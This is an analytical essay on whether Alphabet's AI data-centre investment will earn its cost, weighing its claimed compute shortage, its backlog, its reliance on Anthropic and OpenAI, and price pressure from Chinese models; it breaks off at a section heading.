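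Deseret News reported in June 2001 that only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active. The price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 telephone conversations had fallen from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million, or by about 60% a year. Several of the companies that built the networks, including Global Crossing, went bankrupt, according to NYU Stern's *Letter from the Dean*. If the price of compute also fell by about 60% a year, the invented hall would earn less than its running costs in year three, and its owner would switch it off, having recovered $3.6 billion of the $10 billion.

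Demand quadrupled in four years, but the investors still lost their money.

It is unclear how much of this was overbuilding. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the routes that companies built from those they swapped or leased from each other, which several companies could each count as their own. It finds too much entry only in the swapping and leasing, and concludes that the physical building was not excessive. This can be reconciled with Odlyzko's figures, because a route can hold any number of strands and most of the 500-fold increase came from better equipment at the ends of the fibre. On this view, the industry was hurt less by digging too many trenches than by the collapse in the price of its product when the technology improved. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the boom partly to changes in regulation,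 so the shortage of 1997 was only one cause.

An important difference between AI and fibre is that customers are using the chips that the hyperscalers install, while most of the fibre was unused. Also, no equipment will make an installed chip a hundred times as fast, although better software can get a good deal more out of it. A repeat of the fibre glut would require demand to fall far short of expectations, or new chips to become so much cheaper to run that the old ones couldn't compete.

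### Airlines, full and unprofitable

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI boom, prefers to compare the AI companies with airlines. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) summarises his argument. The companies are all building "more or less the same product", so they fight price wars while their operating costs stay high. They also depend on outside suppliers for hardware that loses value as better versions come out.

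Airlines in 2026 show that an industry can be short of capacity and still earn too little. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, expects them to fill a record 84.0% of their seats this year. CAPA's *IATA AGM* (2026) states that "the industry's problem is not demand." Airlines can't get enough aircraft, and the makers' backlog is 18,100 planes, more than half the number now flying. Yet IATA expects airlines to earn a 4.3% return on invested capital, when their investors need about 8.5%.

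2026 is an unfair year to judge by because a war in the Middle East has raised the price of jet fuel by almost 70%. But the return in 2025 was only 6.6%, and IATA concedes that the industry as a whole earns less than its cost of capital even in its best years. Airlines raised fares this year by about 7% per passenger-kilometre, but their operating costs are rising faster than their revenue, by 13% compared with 9.4%.

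The shortage of planes has made money mainly for the firms that lease them out, whose rates are at a record. Airlines pay those rates, and they also pay to maintain older planes they would rather have replaced. A hyperscaler is in both positions, because it sells scarce compute and buys scarce chips and memory. Keynes thought the buyer's higher costs usually mattered more in the short run, because when everyone rushes to buy the same kind of equipment, its price rises and the return on it falls before any extra output reaches the market.

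The airline comparison suits Alphabet less well than most. Google's TPUs let it avoid part of the higher price that the chip shortage causes, though it still needs other companies to make the chips and supply the memory. A company that keeps its data and software in Google Cloud can't switch providers as easily as a passenger can switch airlines. Google also has only a handful of rivals its own size, while IATA has more than 370 member airlines. Marcus's argument works better against selling language models, which Alphabet also does, because those customers can often switch in an afternoon.

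### What a seller can do with a queue

A company with more customers than it can serve has some influence over what it charges. The discussion so far has left this out by treating both the shortage and prices as outside Alphabet's control.

The owner can charge more during a shortage. In the example where prices fall by 10% a year, suppose the owner starts 10% higher, at $4.4 billion. The return roughly doubles, from 5% to about 11%, because the extra revenue adds no costs.

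The owner can also insist on long contracts. In the worst case, where market prices fall by 20% a year, signing a tenant for the first three years at the opening price would raise the amount the hall recovers from $8.4 billion to $10.7 billion, a return of about 3%. With a five-year contract, the fall in prices wouldn't matter as long as the tenant kept paying. Since the owner can choose among customers, it can prefer those likely to keep paying, such as a profitable bank over a start-up that needs new funding every year.

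This is a serious reply to Wood, whose argument depends on prices falling before the data centres have earned back their cost. A shortage is the right time to lock in prices. If Alphabet has done so on a large scale, with tenants who can pay, the current shortage does protect its future revenue.

This has limits. Customers know that compute has been getting cheaper, and one that expects prices to keep falling will ask for a shorter contract or a discount. The tenants most willing to commit to enormous amounts years ahead may have the least certain income. High prices also encourage rivals to build. Each rival has its own queue of customers, but the same customer may be in several queues, so together the rivals can build more capacity than customers need.

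### The premise the argument needs

A company can be short of capacity and still fail to earn a return, though Porat said it is illogical to claim both about Alphabet. The invented hall with prices falling by 20% a year is full every day and has customers waiting, yet it loses $1.6 billion. The airlines are a real case that comes close.

A more modest version of her argument is sound. If customers are waiting, new capacity won't stand idle when it opens, and the owner can probably charge at least a little more than it does now. That is enough to rebut the claim that Alphabet is building data centres nobody wants.

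To conclude from the shortage that the spending will pay, Porat must also assume that customers will be able and willing to pay more than the full cost of the capacity, including the return investors require, over the whole life of the chips. For the invented hall, if investors want 10%, that means prices can fall by no more than about 5% a year. With this assumption, her conclusion follows, but it would follow even without a shortage, as long as the capacity stayed in use. The shortage is good evidence for the assumption only over the first year or two of the chips' life.

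Porat's own two conditions, one about revenue and one about cost, already concede that a shortage isn't enough.

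## Is Alphabet short of computing capacity?

Porat's premise that Alphabet is short of computing capacity is very probably true. On every earnings call from October 2025 to October 2026, Alphabet's executives said the company could not fully meet demand for compute. Alphabet has also been renting capacity from other companies, which it would be unlikely to do if its own chips were idle. Nobody outside the company can say how big the shortage is, and part of it depends on how Alphabet allocates the capacity it has.

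### Five calls with investors

Alphabet's finance chief, Ashkenazi, said on 29 October 2025 that "we have more demand than we have supply", according to the company's transcript, *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). She expected supply to stay tight through 2026, although Google was installing servers and building data centres faster than before.

By the next call, on 4 February 2026, Alphabet was planning to roughly double its capex, and an analyst asked how it would close the capacity gap. Pichai replied that this depended on what the company had done in earlier years. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), he said he expected to "go through the year in a supply-constrained way", so most of the new spending was for capacity in later years.

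Pichai was more specific on 29 April. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) he says that Google Cloud's revenue "would have been higher if we were able to meet the demand". He was telling investors that Google had lost sales in a finished quarter for lack of capacity. They could sue if that were false, so it is a bigger commitment than calling demand strong, which an executive can do in almost any quarter. He didn't say how much revenue Google had lost.

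Ashkenazi said on 22 July that "we're still in a supply-constrained environment" and that the company had been telling investors so for several quarters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem grows* described that constraint as unlikely to ease soon.

The fifth call took place on 28 October, 16 days after Porat spoke. Pichai said Google was working to bring more capacity online, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call on the news site NetEase. He also said a lack of compute had held back Gemini 4 Argon, the model Google had launched two weeks earlier. Even so, developers' use of Argon in its first week grew 3.5 times as fast as their use of Gemini 3 had. Alphabet was still describing itself as short of compute, but a popular new model can cause a shortage for a few weeks even at a company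 that normally has enough.

Alphabet's executives have a reason to talk about shortages, because shortages make heavy spending look prudent. Their statements alone are weak evidence, but their account has been consistent for a year, and Ashkenazi's forecast that supply would stay tight in 2026 appears to have been right.

### Who goes without

Google DeepMind gets the scarce compute first because, as Pichai told an analyst in April, the rest of the business depends on DeepMind's models. The long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Google Cloud come next.

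So some of Google Cloud's customers may be waiting for capacity that DeepMind is using. Alphabet could have served more of them from the same data centres by training less. Its choice may well be right, but it means that Alphabet is "constrained" partly because of how much compute it gives to research. Customers stop buying when the price gets too high, whereas a research team can always use more compute and is limited only by its budget. Pichai's remark about lost revenue is good evidence that some paying customers went without, but not that they account for most of the shortage.

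Google Cloud still had some capacity to sell in the first quarter of 2026. It won new customers at twice the rate of a year earlier, and existing customers used 45% more than they had initially committed to, up from just over 30% the quarter before. This extra use is better evidence of demand than signed contracts, because customers chose to pay for it. The shortage is probably worst for AI chips and milder for the storage and databases that cloud customers also buy.

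### Revenue growth mostly measures supply

Google Cloud's revenue has grown faster in each of the last five quarters, and its backlog has more than tripled. The second-quarter figures below come from Futurum Group's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026*, and the third-quarter backlog comes from 网易.

| Quarter | Cloud revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Backlog at the end | Rise in backlog over the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
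| Q3 2025 | $15.2 billion | 34% | $155 billion | $49 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $17.7 billion | 48% | $240 billion | $85 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $20.0 billion | 63% | $462 billion | $222 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $24.8 billion | 82% | $514 billion | $52 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $30.7 billion | 103% | $561 billion | $47 billion |

If a company sells everything it can supply, its revenue can grow only as fast as its capacity or its prices, and the revenue figures leave out customers it can't serve. The acceleration in revenue growth from 34% to 103% therefore mainly shows that Google brought a lot more capacity into use and that customers took it up. That is strong evidence against a glut, and Cloud's operating margin, which widened from 23.7% to 36.2% over the year, gives no sign that Google had to cut prices to fill unused capacity. But the faster growth doesn't show that customers were still waiting for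 capacity at the end of September.

*Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes Luke Lango, an independent analyst, who concluded from the same results that customers plainly wanted the buildout and that Alphabet's problem was how to pay for it. His claim about demand is fair, as long as it refers to the capacity Google has already opened.

### Rented computers and sold ones

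Some of Cloud's revenue growth came from outside Google's data centres. Google has begun to sell TPU systems, complete machines that customers install in their own buildings. Cloud revenue first included these sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Google also bought the security company Wiz in March and added its revenue to Cloud's.

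Selling a TPU system makes revenue jump more than renting it out does. If a customer bought a system for $1 billion, Google would record the full amount at about the time it delivered the machines. If the customer instead rented the same machines in a Google data centre for five years, paying $1.5 billion in all, Google would record $75 million a quarter. Ashkenazi warned in April that hardware revenue would vary from quarter to quarter with the timing of shipments.

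Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, joined the October call to talk about this business. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Kurian called TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to Cloud's growth. He added that Google Cloud Platform, the part of Cloud that rents out computing and sells access to AI models, had grown very strongly even without them.

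A rough calculation suggests that Kurian is right. TPU systems would have had to bring in about $6 billion of the third quarter's $30.7 billion for the rest of Google Cloud to have grown by only 63%, the whole division's growth rate in the first quarter. The $6 billion looks too high. In April, Ashkenazi said that ordinary cloud contracts made up most of the $462 billion backlog, so hardware contracts came to less than $231 billion. She expected only "a small percent" of the hardware revenue to arrive in 2026. If she meant 3%, hardware would bring in at most about $7 billion in the whole year. Google has signed more contracts since, so this isn't a firm limit. Still, growth in revenue from rented compute and software very likely accelerated too, though by less than the headline figure of 103% suggests.

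### The backlog is not a waiting list

The backlog is a poor measure of today's shortage. It includes any contract signed in 2026 for capacity that starts in 2028, even though the customer isn't waiting for capacity now, and it leaves out customers Google turns away.

The backlog also rose by $222 billion in the first quarter of 2026 partly because Google began to include TPU hardware. Since then it has grown by about $50 billion a quarter. (A good deal of it rests on a few AI labs, which matters more for whether Google will collect the money than for whether it is short of chips.)

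The backlog does show how much capacity Google has already promised. In April and July, Alphabet expected to turn just over half of the backlog into revenue within 24 months, and in October it expected to turn a little over 55%. On the October figures, that is about $309 billion in two years, or an average of $39 billion a quarter. Google Cloud's total revenue in the third quarter was $30.7 billion. Google must therefore deliver about 25% more than it does now, on average, before it sells anything to new customers or sells existing customers more than they contracted for.

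That is less daunting than $561 billion sounds, because Cloud revenue rose 24% between the second and third quarters. Another quarter of similar growth would bring it close to the average it needs. In April, an analyst asked Ashkenazi whether Alphabet's planned capex could serve such a backlog. She said capex would rise to meet demand but did not yet give a figure for 2027.

The part of the backlog due within two years grew by about $50 billion in the third quarter, roughly as much as the whole backlog did. If new customers were having to wait longer, most of the growth would be in the part due later, so there is no sign here of waits getting longer. But the part due within two years could also have grown because older contracts move inside that window as time passes, and because Google expects to deliver most of the TPU systems in 2027.

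### What Alphabet pays other companies for

Alphabet plans to use more third-party compute in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to NetEase's account of the October call, even though this will reduce Cloud's profit margin for a while. That plan is more convincing evidence of a shortage than the company's growth figures.

Google has spent more than a decade learning to run data centres cheaply. When it rents capacity, it pays the owner's profit on top of the cost, which it would be unlikely to do if it had enough suitable capacity of its own. Renting also suits a company that isn't sure how long demand will last, because a lease can end before a building wears out. The leases are therefore good evidence of a shortage now, but little evidence of whether Alphabet expects it to continue.

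Efficiency gains haven't ended the shortage either. Alphabet cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% during 2025, partly by getting more work out of its machines, which adds capacity without adding chips. Google was still short of compute because use grew so fast. The number of tokens its models process for customers who connect to them directly more than quadrupled in the year to October 2026.

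Third-quarter capex is harder to interpret. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* that it came to $51.4 billion, below the $55.1 billion analysts had expected. Alphabet kept its forecast for the year, and Rijo calculates that meeting it would require spending between $63 billion and $73 billion in the fourth quarter. Alphabet may have spent less than expected because it was waiting for deliveries, or because some bills did not arrive until October. Ashkenazi had said in February that the availability of supplies, component prices and the timing of payments would make capex vary from quarter to quarter.

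### Three signs of slack

Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The earnings release doesn't explain the increase. Rising inventory is a common sign that a company has made more than it can sell, so the increase looks strange for a company that says it can't get enough computing equipment.

Kurian explained much of the rise in inventory on the October call. Google has to buy components and assemble TPU systems before it can deliver them, and he said that signed contracts covered all the TPU inventory. That is plausible because servers that Google installs for its own use count as capex, not inventory. The inventory figure is therefore almost no evidence of whether Google's data centres are full. It could still become a problem if customers delay delivery because their own buildings are late. Inventory should fall in 2027 as Google ships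 the systems. If it keeps rising while hardware revenue disappoints, Kurian's explanation will look weaker.

Another sign is an index based on waiting times at Anthropic's servers, which implied that they were 26% less busy than at their peak in early 2026. If they were 95% busy at the peak, for example, they would now be about 70% busy. But waiting times are an indirect measure. They fall when users leave, but also when a company adds chips, improves its software or moves people to a smaller model. If Anthropic added capacity faster than it gained users, some of its suppliers, which include Google, had just sold it a lot of compute. Lower use wouldn't reduce what Anthropic has already agreed to pay Google, but it could reduce how much Anthropic buys in its next contract.

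Meta has held talks about renting out data centres. It builds them for its own products, so the talks suggest that it has, or soon will have, more capacity than it needs. It may also have found that it could earn more by renting out capacity than by using it. Whatever its reasons, one hyperscaler can have capacity to spare while another is turning customers away, so the industry as a whole may be less short than Alphabet is. Any space that Meta lets will compete with Google's.

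None of the three signs measures how much of its own capacity Google is using, so they don't contradict what its executives have said. But they make it less safe to assume that the shortage is equally severe everywhere or will last.

### Chips, power or buildings?

To serve customers, Google needs chips, electricity to run them and finished buildings to house them. If any one is missing, it can't earn money from the other two, so a company can have plenty of chips and still be short of capacity.

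Asked in February what kept him up at night, Pichai answered with compute capacity and mentioned power, land and supply chains. That covers nearly everything, but other things Alphabet has said and done suggest that powered buildings are the slowest part:

- Pichai said that supply in 2026 depended on decisions from earlier years. That fits buildings and power connections better than chips, which take less time to obtain.
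- In March 2026 Alphabet completed its purchase of Intersect, a company that develops data centres and energy infrastructure.
- Google sells TPU systems to customers who supply their own buildings and electricity. If it were desperately short of chips and had powered halls waiting for them, it would have good reason to keep them.

The last of these is only suggestive, because in April Pichai gave two other reasons for the sales: some customers, such as trading firms, want the machines on their own premises, and bigger production runs give Google economies of scale.

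Some evidence also suggests a shortage of chips. Intel said that a lack of memory, packaging (the step that joins a chip to its memory and connections) and other components had held back its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). Intel's processors aren't TPUs, but making either requires some of the same parts. Google also still runs its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full use. New chips do far more work per unit of electricity, so a company short only of power would gain by replacing the old ones. This suggests that Google can't easily get enough new chips, or that its older buildings can't hold them.

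Alphabet's spending is consistent with a shortage of both chips and data-centre buildings. In each of the three quarters to March 2026, the company put about 60% of its investment in technical infrastructure into servers and 40% into data centres and networking equipment. If it had been short of only chips or only buildings, it would have had a reason to change that split.

Alphabet is therefore best described as short of finished capacity, meaning chips that are installed, powered and running. Buildings and electricity probably limit how fast it can add capacity, but chips aren't plentiful either. A shortage of powered buildings supports Porat's argument better than a shortage of chips in one way, because rivals can't end it quickly by placing a large order with Nvidia. But it also weakens her argument, because when electricity is scarce, old chips use power that newer ones could put to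 better use, so Alphabet may have to replace today's chips sooner.

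## How much of the demand rests on OpenAI and Anthropic?

Roughly 40% to 50% of the big cloud companies' backlog depends on OpenAI and Anthropic, which have promised to spend far more on compute than they now earn. This is Wood's strongest point against Porat, because Porat argues from how much compute customers want, and the value of their orders depends on how much they can eventually pay.

According to Long Yue, Wood's October quarterly puts the combined backlog of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle at $2.34 trillion in mid-2026, up 186% in a year, with the two labs accounting for about half. It also cites an estimate by Jefferies' technology analysts that the labs provided about 45% of Google Cloud Platform's revenue in the second quarter, compared with 25% at Microsoft's Azure and 6% at Amazon's cloud. The analysts expected Amazon's share to at least double in the third quarter. If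 these estimates are right, Google's cloud business depends more on the labs for revenue than Microsoft's or Amazon's does.

### Are the shares right?

Half of the backlog would be $1.17 trillion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion. In September, Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* put OpenAI's compute commitments at about $750 billion. Even if OpenAI owed all of that to the four companies, the two commitments would total about $1.03 trillion, or 44% of the backlog. Wood's "half" therefore looks slightly high, but not by enough to weaken his point.

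The other half of the backlog supports Porat's case. Customers other than the labs account for about $1.17 trillion, which is more than the four companies' whole backlog a year earlier, about $0.82 trillion. Orders from these customers therefore grew by at least 43% in a year, and by more if the labs made up any of the earlier backlog.

The 45% estimate is harder to check because it is a share of the cloud platform's revenue, which Alphabet doesn't publish separately. Google Cloud's total revenue, $24.8 billion in the second quarter, also includes Google Workspace, its office software. If the platform brought in three-quarters of that total, the labs' 45% share would be about $8.4 billion, or 34% of Google Cloud's revenue.

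Even that seems high. Sean's figures imply that Anthropic spent about $5.6 billion on compute across all its suppliers in the second quarter. OpenAI would have had to pay Google at least $2.8 billion to make up the difference, although its biggest contracts are with other companies. Perhaps the analysts also counted what businesses pay to use Anthropic's Claude models through Google. Cloud marketplaces, where Google and its rivals sell other companies' software, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google would lose such sales if Claude became less popular, but they don't depend on how much cash Anthropic has.

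### What Anthropic has promised Google

Anthropic disclosed its contracts in its stock market prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and in later amendments. It must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, an average of about $16.5 billion a year, and must pay the difference if it uses less. This binding commitment is smaller and spread over more years than the $200 billion over five years that Parameter, a news site, had reported earlier.

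Anthropic also expects to take more TPU compute from 2028 to 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic leaves this compute out of its table of obligations. The $121.3 billion minimum is at most 22% of Google's $561 billion backlog. If Google counts the additional TPU compute as contracted, Anthropic's share would be between 44% and 48%. Any orders from OpenAI would be in addition to Anthropic's share.

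### Can the labs pay?

Anthropic can pay for the next year or so. In the third quarter, it had $16.96 billion of revenue and spent $9.86 billion of that on compute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, so Wood is right that Anthropic was losing money in the latest quarter. But the loss includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

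(Anthropic's net losses look much worse, at $80.7 billion in the first half of the year alone. Most of that came from debt that its lender can convert into shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the debt, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. This tells us almost nothing about whether it can pay its rent.)

Anthropic's compute bills are about to grow. According to Sean, $69.8 billion of its commitments fell due in the 12 months after September. Its compute spending in the third quarter was equivalent to about $39 billion a year. To keep compute at the third quarter's 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue a year. In November its run rate, the latest pace of sales projected over a full year, was $81 billion. If sales stayed at that level, compute would take 86% of revenue. Anthropic could sustain that for a while, because it had about $147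 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit even before it listed.

After that, it depends on customers who have committed to very little. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's backlog of customer commitments was about $10.8 billion in June, or about 1.2% of the $895.4 billion it has committed to pay, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

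OpenAI's position is harder to judge and probably weaker. The Financial Times reported on 8 October that OpenAI's run rate was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, not the $70 billion that investors had been discussing. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that investors had raised OpenAI's figure to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI's doesn't. Part of Anthropic's apparent lead therefore comes from this difference in accounting.

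OpenAI expected to spend more than $25 billion on training in 2026, according to Nusca (2026), in *The problem with AI buyers (and investors)*. That is half a year's revenue at September's pace, and it excludes the cost of answering users' questions and paying other staff. OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the website Your AI Reference (2026). But Futurum, in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, expects OpenAI to keep burning cash for longer than Anthropic, which projects positive cash flow by 2027 or 2028.

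If one of the labs fails to pay, it is more likely to be OpenAI. That would probably hurt Microsoft and Oracle more than Alphabet, whose known exposure is mostly to Anthropic.

### Did Anthropic's growth flatten?

Shontell wrote in October that new figures suggested Anthropic's growth "may have flattened", linking to a newsletter. Anthropic gave investors those figures on 14 October, when it said third-quarter revenue had reached $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*).

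Anthropic's revenue grew much more slowly in the third quarter than in the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, compares the 47% rise with 144% in the previous quarter. The increase was also smaller in dollars, at $5.4 billion instead of $6.8 billion. Still, at 47% a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

The November run rate of $81 billion supports the same reading, since it is about 19% above the third quarter's average pace. However, Ehsan (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* that the filing also contains a warning that growth may slow sharply.

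Price cuts don't seem to explain much of the slowdown. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, less than 4% of the total. A shortage of compute may have mattered more. In a November survey that Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. If Anthropic was turning away work that customers would have paid for, its revenue understates demand, just as Google Cloud's does.

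### How the money goes round

The circularity that Wood sees in the hyperscalers' profits is easier to follow with invented numbers:

1. A hyperscaler pays $10 billion for new shares in a lab.
2. Over the next year, the lab pays the hyperscaler $8 billion to rent compute. Supplying it costs the hyperscaler $5 billion, so it reports an operating profit of $3 billion.
3. The lab uses the compute to build a better model and win customers. New investors buy its shares at twice the old price.
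4. The hyperscaler's shares are now worth $20 billion. It adds the $10 billion gain to its profit, as non-operating income.

The hyperscaler has reported $13 billion of profit before tax, but it has $7 billion less cash than when it started.

How worrying this is depends on where the lab gets the $8 billion in the second step. The hyperscaler is in effect paying itself if the money comes from its own investment, but money from the lab's customers is ordinary revenue. Anthropic has moved from the first situation towards the second. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), it spent about twice its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025, so investors must have paid at least half the bill. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue exceeded its compute bill by $7 billion.

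Google has a large investment in Anthropic, but nobody outside the companies knows its exact size. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes in *Adding it Up* that Alphabet's filings refer only to "a private company". An agreement caps Google's stake at 14.99%, and Parameter reports a stake of about 14% and pledges of up to $40 billion. Anthropic listed on 19 November at nearly $1.5 trillion, so each 1% stake was worth about $15 billion.

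Broadcom, which designs custom chips for hyperscalers, has a more plainly circular arrangement. It has agreed to provide up to $42 billion of credit that Anthropic can use only to pay rent on Broadcom's own equipment. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Anthropic can't draw it as cash. At least for this equipment, rent payments aren't evidence that Anthropic could pay without Broadcom's credit.

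### Paper gains and operating profit

Wood's comparison of the hyperscalers' profits with their non-operating income concerns the fourth step. Much of that income came from Alphabet, which gained $99 billion in the second quarter alone on stakes in companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic, according to ifeng's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%* (2026) ("Investment losses of $8.6 billion: Google's parent sees third-quarter net profit fall 25%"). Not all of that gain was circular, because SpaceX's value depends little on renting computers from Google.

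The comparison may also be slightly unfair, because companies usually report profit after tax but non-operating income before it. If tax takes 20% of the $224 billion rise in non-operating income, that rise would have added about $179 billion to profit. The other $43 billion of the $222 billion rise in profit would have come from everything else. Wood would still be right that paper gains produced most of the increase.

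The cloud business itself is profitable. Google Cloud's operating profit, which excludes gains and losses on shares, was $11.12 billion in the third quarter, up from $3.59 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet's total operating profit rose by 30% in the same quarter, even though it made a paper loss on its stakes. But operating profit includes the labs' rent, so a lab that pays with investors' money can still make a cloud division look healthier than it is.

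### If a large tenant pays half

Suppose Anthropic pays Google only half the contracted amount and gives back half the capacity. Anthropic would still owe the rest under the contract, so it would have to default or renegotiate. Google might well agree to renegotiate, because pressing for the full amount could damage a company it partly owns.

The table shows how much revenue Google would lose each year. The second column uses the present minimum, and the third adds the TPU compute planned for 2028 to 2031, which would raise the average to about $51 billion a year. Google's costs stay the same throughout, so its profit would fall by as much as its revenue.

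| What happens to the freed capacity | On $16.5 billion a year | On $51 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Google re-lets it at once at the same price | nothing | nothing |
| Google re-lets it at once at half the price | $4.1 billion | $13 billion |
| Google can't re-let it | $8.3 billion | $25 billion |

Google Cloud's operating profit was running at about $44 billion a year in the third quarter. Under the present contract, re-letting the compute at half price would reduce that profit by about 9%, which would be unwelcome but not capital destruction on Wood's scale. With the extra compute, it would reduce today's profit by 29%, although Google Cloud will presumably be bigger by then.

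Google's shares in Anthropic would lose value at the same time, and this would probably be the larger loss. If Anthropic's market value halved, even a 10% stake would lose $75 billion. That would make Alphabet's results look much worse, but it would not leave any data centre empty.

### Another tenant, or Google itself

Porat can reasonably reply that when computing capacity is short, Google doesn't need any particular customer, because waiting cloud customers or Google DeepMind can use the capacity. If Anthropic failed because customers had switched to a better model, the maker of that model would need more compute. That maker might be Google, which could run Gemini on the same TPUs.

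DeepMind would use the chips without paying rent, but the reply is still adequate if one lab fails while the rest of the industry is healthy.

Renting a lost customer's computing capacity to someone else doesn't work if AI customers weaken together, because Google then loses both the customer and its potential replacements. AI customers are more likely to weaken together than office tenants in unrelated businesses, such as a law firm and a dentist.

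First, the labs rent compute from several providers. If Anthropic halved its spending with all of them, Google, Amazon and Microsoft would have capacity to resell at the same time. Their minimum contracts with Anthropic total about $34 billion a year, so about $17 billion a year of compute would come onto the market, twice what Google alone would have to resell.

There are also few tenants of this size. When Meta held talks in July about renting out up to $10 billion of computing capacity over two years, the prospective tenant was Anthropic, according to Li Jia (李佳) in *小模型本地部署“抢走”云端算力需求* ("Small models running locally 'steal' demand for cloud computing"). Banks and retailers could take over some of a lab's capacity, but a great many of them would be needed.

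The labs' customers could also all cut back for the same reason. Nusca cites a McKinsey survey in which 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's operating earnings. If finance departments start to insist that AI add to earnings, they will cut spending on Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini alike.

Investors could make a revenue shortfall worse by withholding money. According to Rijo's account of the exhibits, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. That protects Google from putting money into a failing company, but the money could stop just when Anthropic needed it to pay the rent.

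Some of the capacity that the labs have ordered from smaller companies may never be built, which would limit the damage to Google by leaving it with less competition for tenants. Patience reports that Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with the neocloud Lambda, which missed a deadline, and that up to $44.6 billion with another, Nscale, depends on financing that nobody has yet found.

Google Cloud's operating margin is 36%, so a general weakening in demand would have to cut its average price by 36%, with nothing else changing, to eliminate its operating profit. Workspace subscriptions would probably hold up, so the cloud platform's prices would have to fall further, by about 48% if the platform brings in three-quarters of the revenue. Token prices fell by slightly more than that between May and October, but the rent on a chip needn't fall as far as the price of the tokens it produces.

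## Do cheap Chinese models destroy the value of American data centres?

Cheap Chinese models threaten the profit from selling American AI models much more than the value of the data centres that run them. The average price of a token roughly halved between May and late September 2026, yet the chips that produce tokens rented for more than at the start of the year. That is only partly reassuring for Alphabet, because it sells models as well as computing, and some of the work could move out of its data centres.

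Long Yue reports that Wood's evidence for a shift in usage to Chinese models comes from OpenRouter, an online marketplace for language models. In the week to 27 September, the leading Chinese models processed 76.1 trillion tokens there, up from 4.4 trillion in late April, while the leading American models processed 14.2 trillion. Wood's figure for the fall in token prices comes from the data company Silicon Data, whose index had reached a record low of $0.98 per million tokens.

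### Whose traffic OpenRouter misses

A developer with an OpenRouter account can send requests to many companies' models and switch between them easily. OpenRouter keeps a small percentage of what the developer pays and passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* attributes much of OpenRouter's growth to developers moving easy and medium-difficulty work to cheaper open models, especially Chinese ones.

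These customers are unusually willing to switch. OpenRouter's figures leave out a bank that buys Gemini directly from Google Cloud and anyone using the Gemini or ChatGPT app. They also leave out Chinese models that companies run on their own servers or buy directly from the developers, so they understate the use of Chinese models too. The investor Tomasz Tunguz finds that token use surges after a model's release because developers test it heavily. Some of September's volume may therefore have been trials.

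Wood's comparison also exaggerates the Chinese lead, because it counts only the leading models on each side. Dong Jing (董静), in *72%的Token消耗却仅占27%的支出* ("72% of token use but only 27% of spending"), reports figures from Bobby Molavi of Goldman Sachs. OpenRouter handled 128.4 trillion tokens in the week of 14 September, and Chinese labs' models accounted for about 69% of its tokens in mid-September. That leaves about 40 trillion for all other labs, nearly three times Wood's figure for the leading American models two weeks later. On this count, the Chinese labs led by about two to one, rather than five to one.

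Even two to one is a large change from late 2025, when open-weight models from all countries handled only about a third of OpenRouter's tokens, according to NeuronFeed's summary of a Mozilla report.

### Google's own traffic is larger

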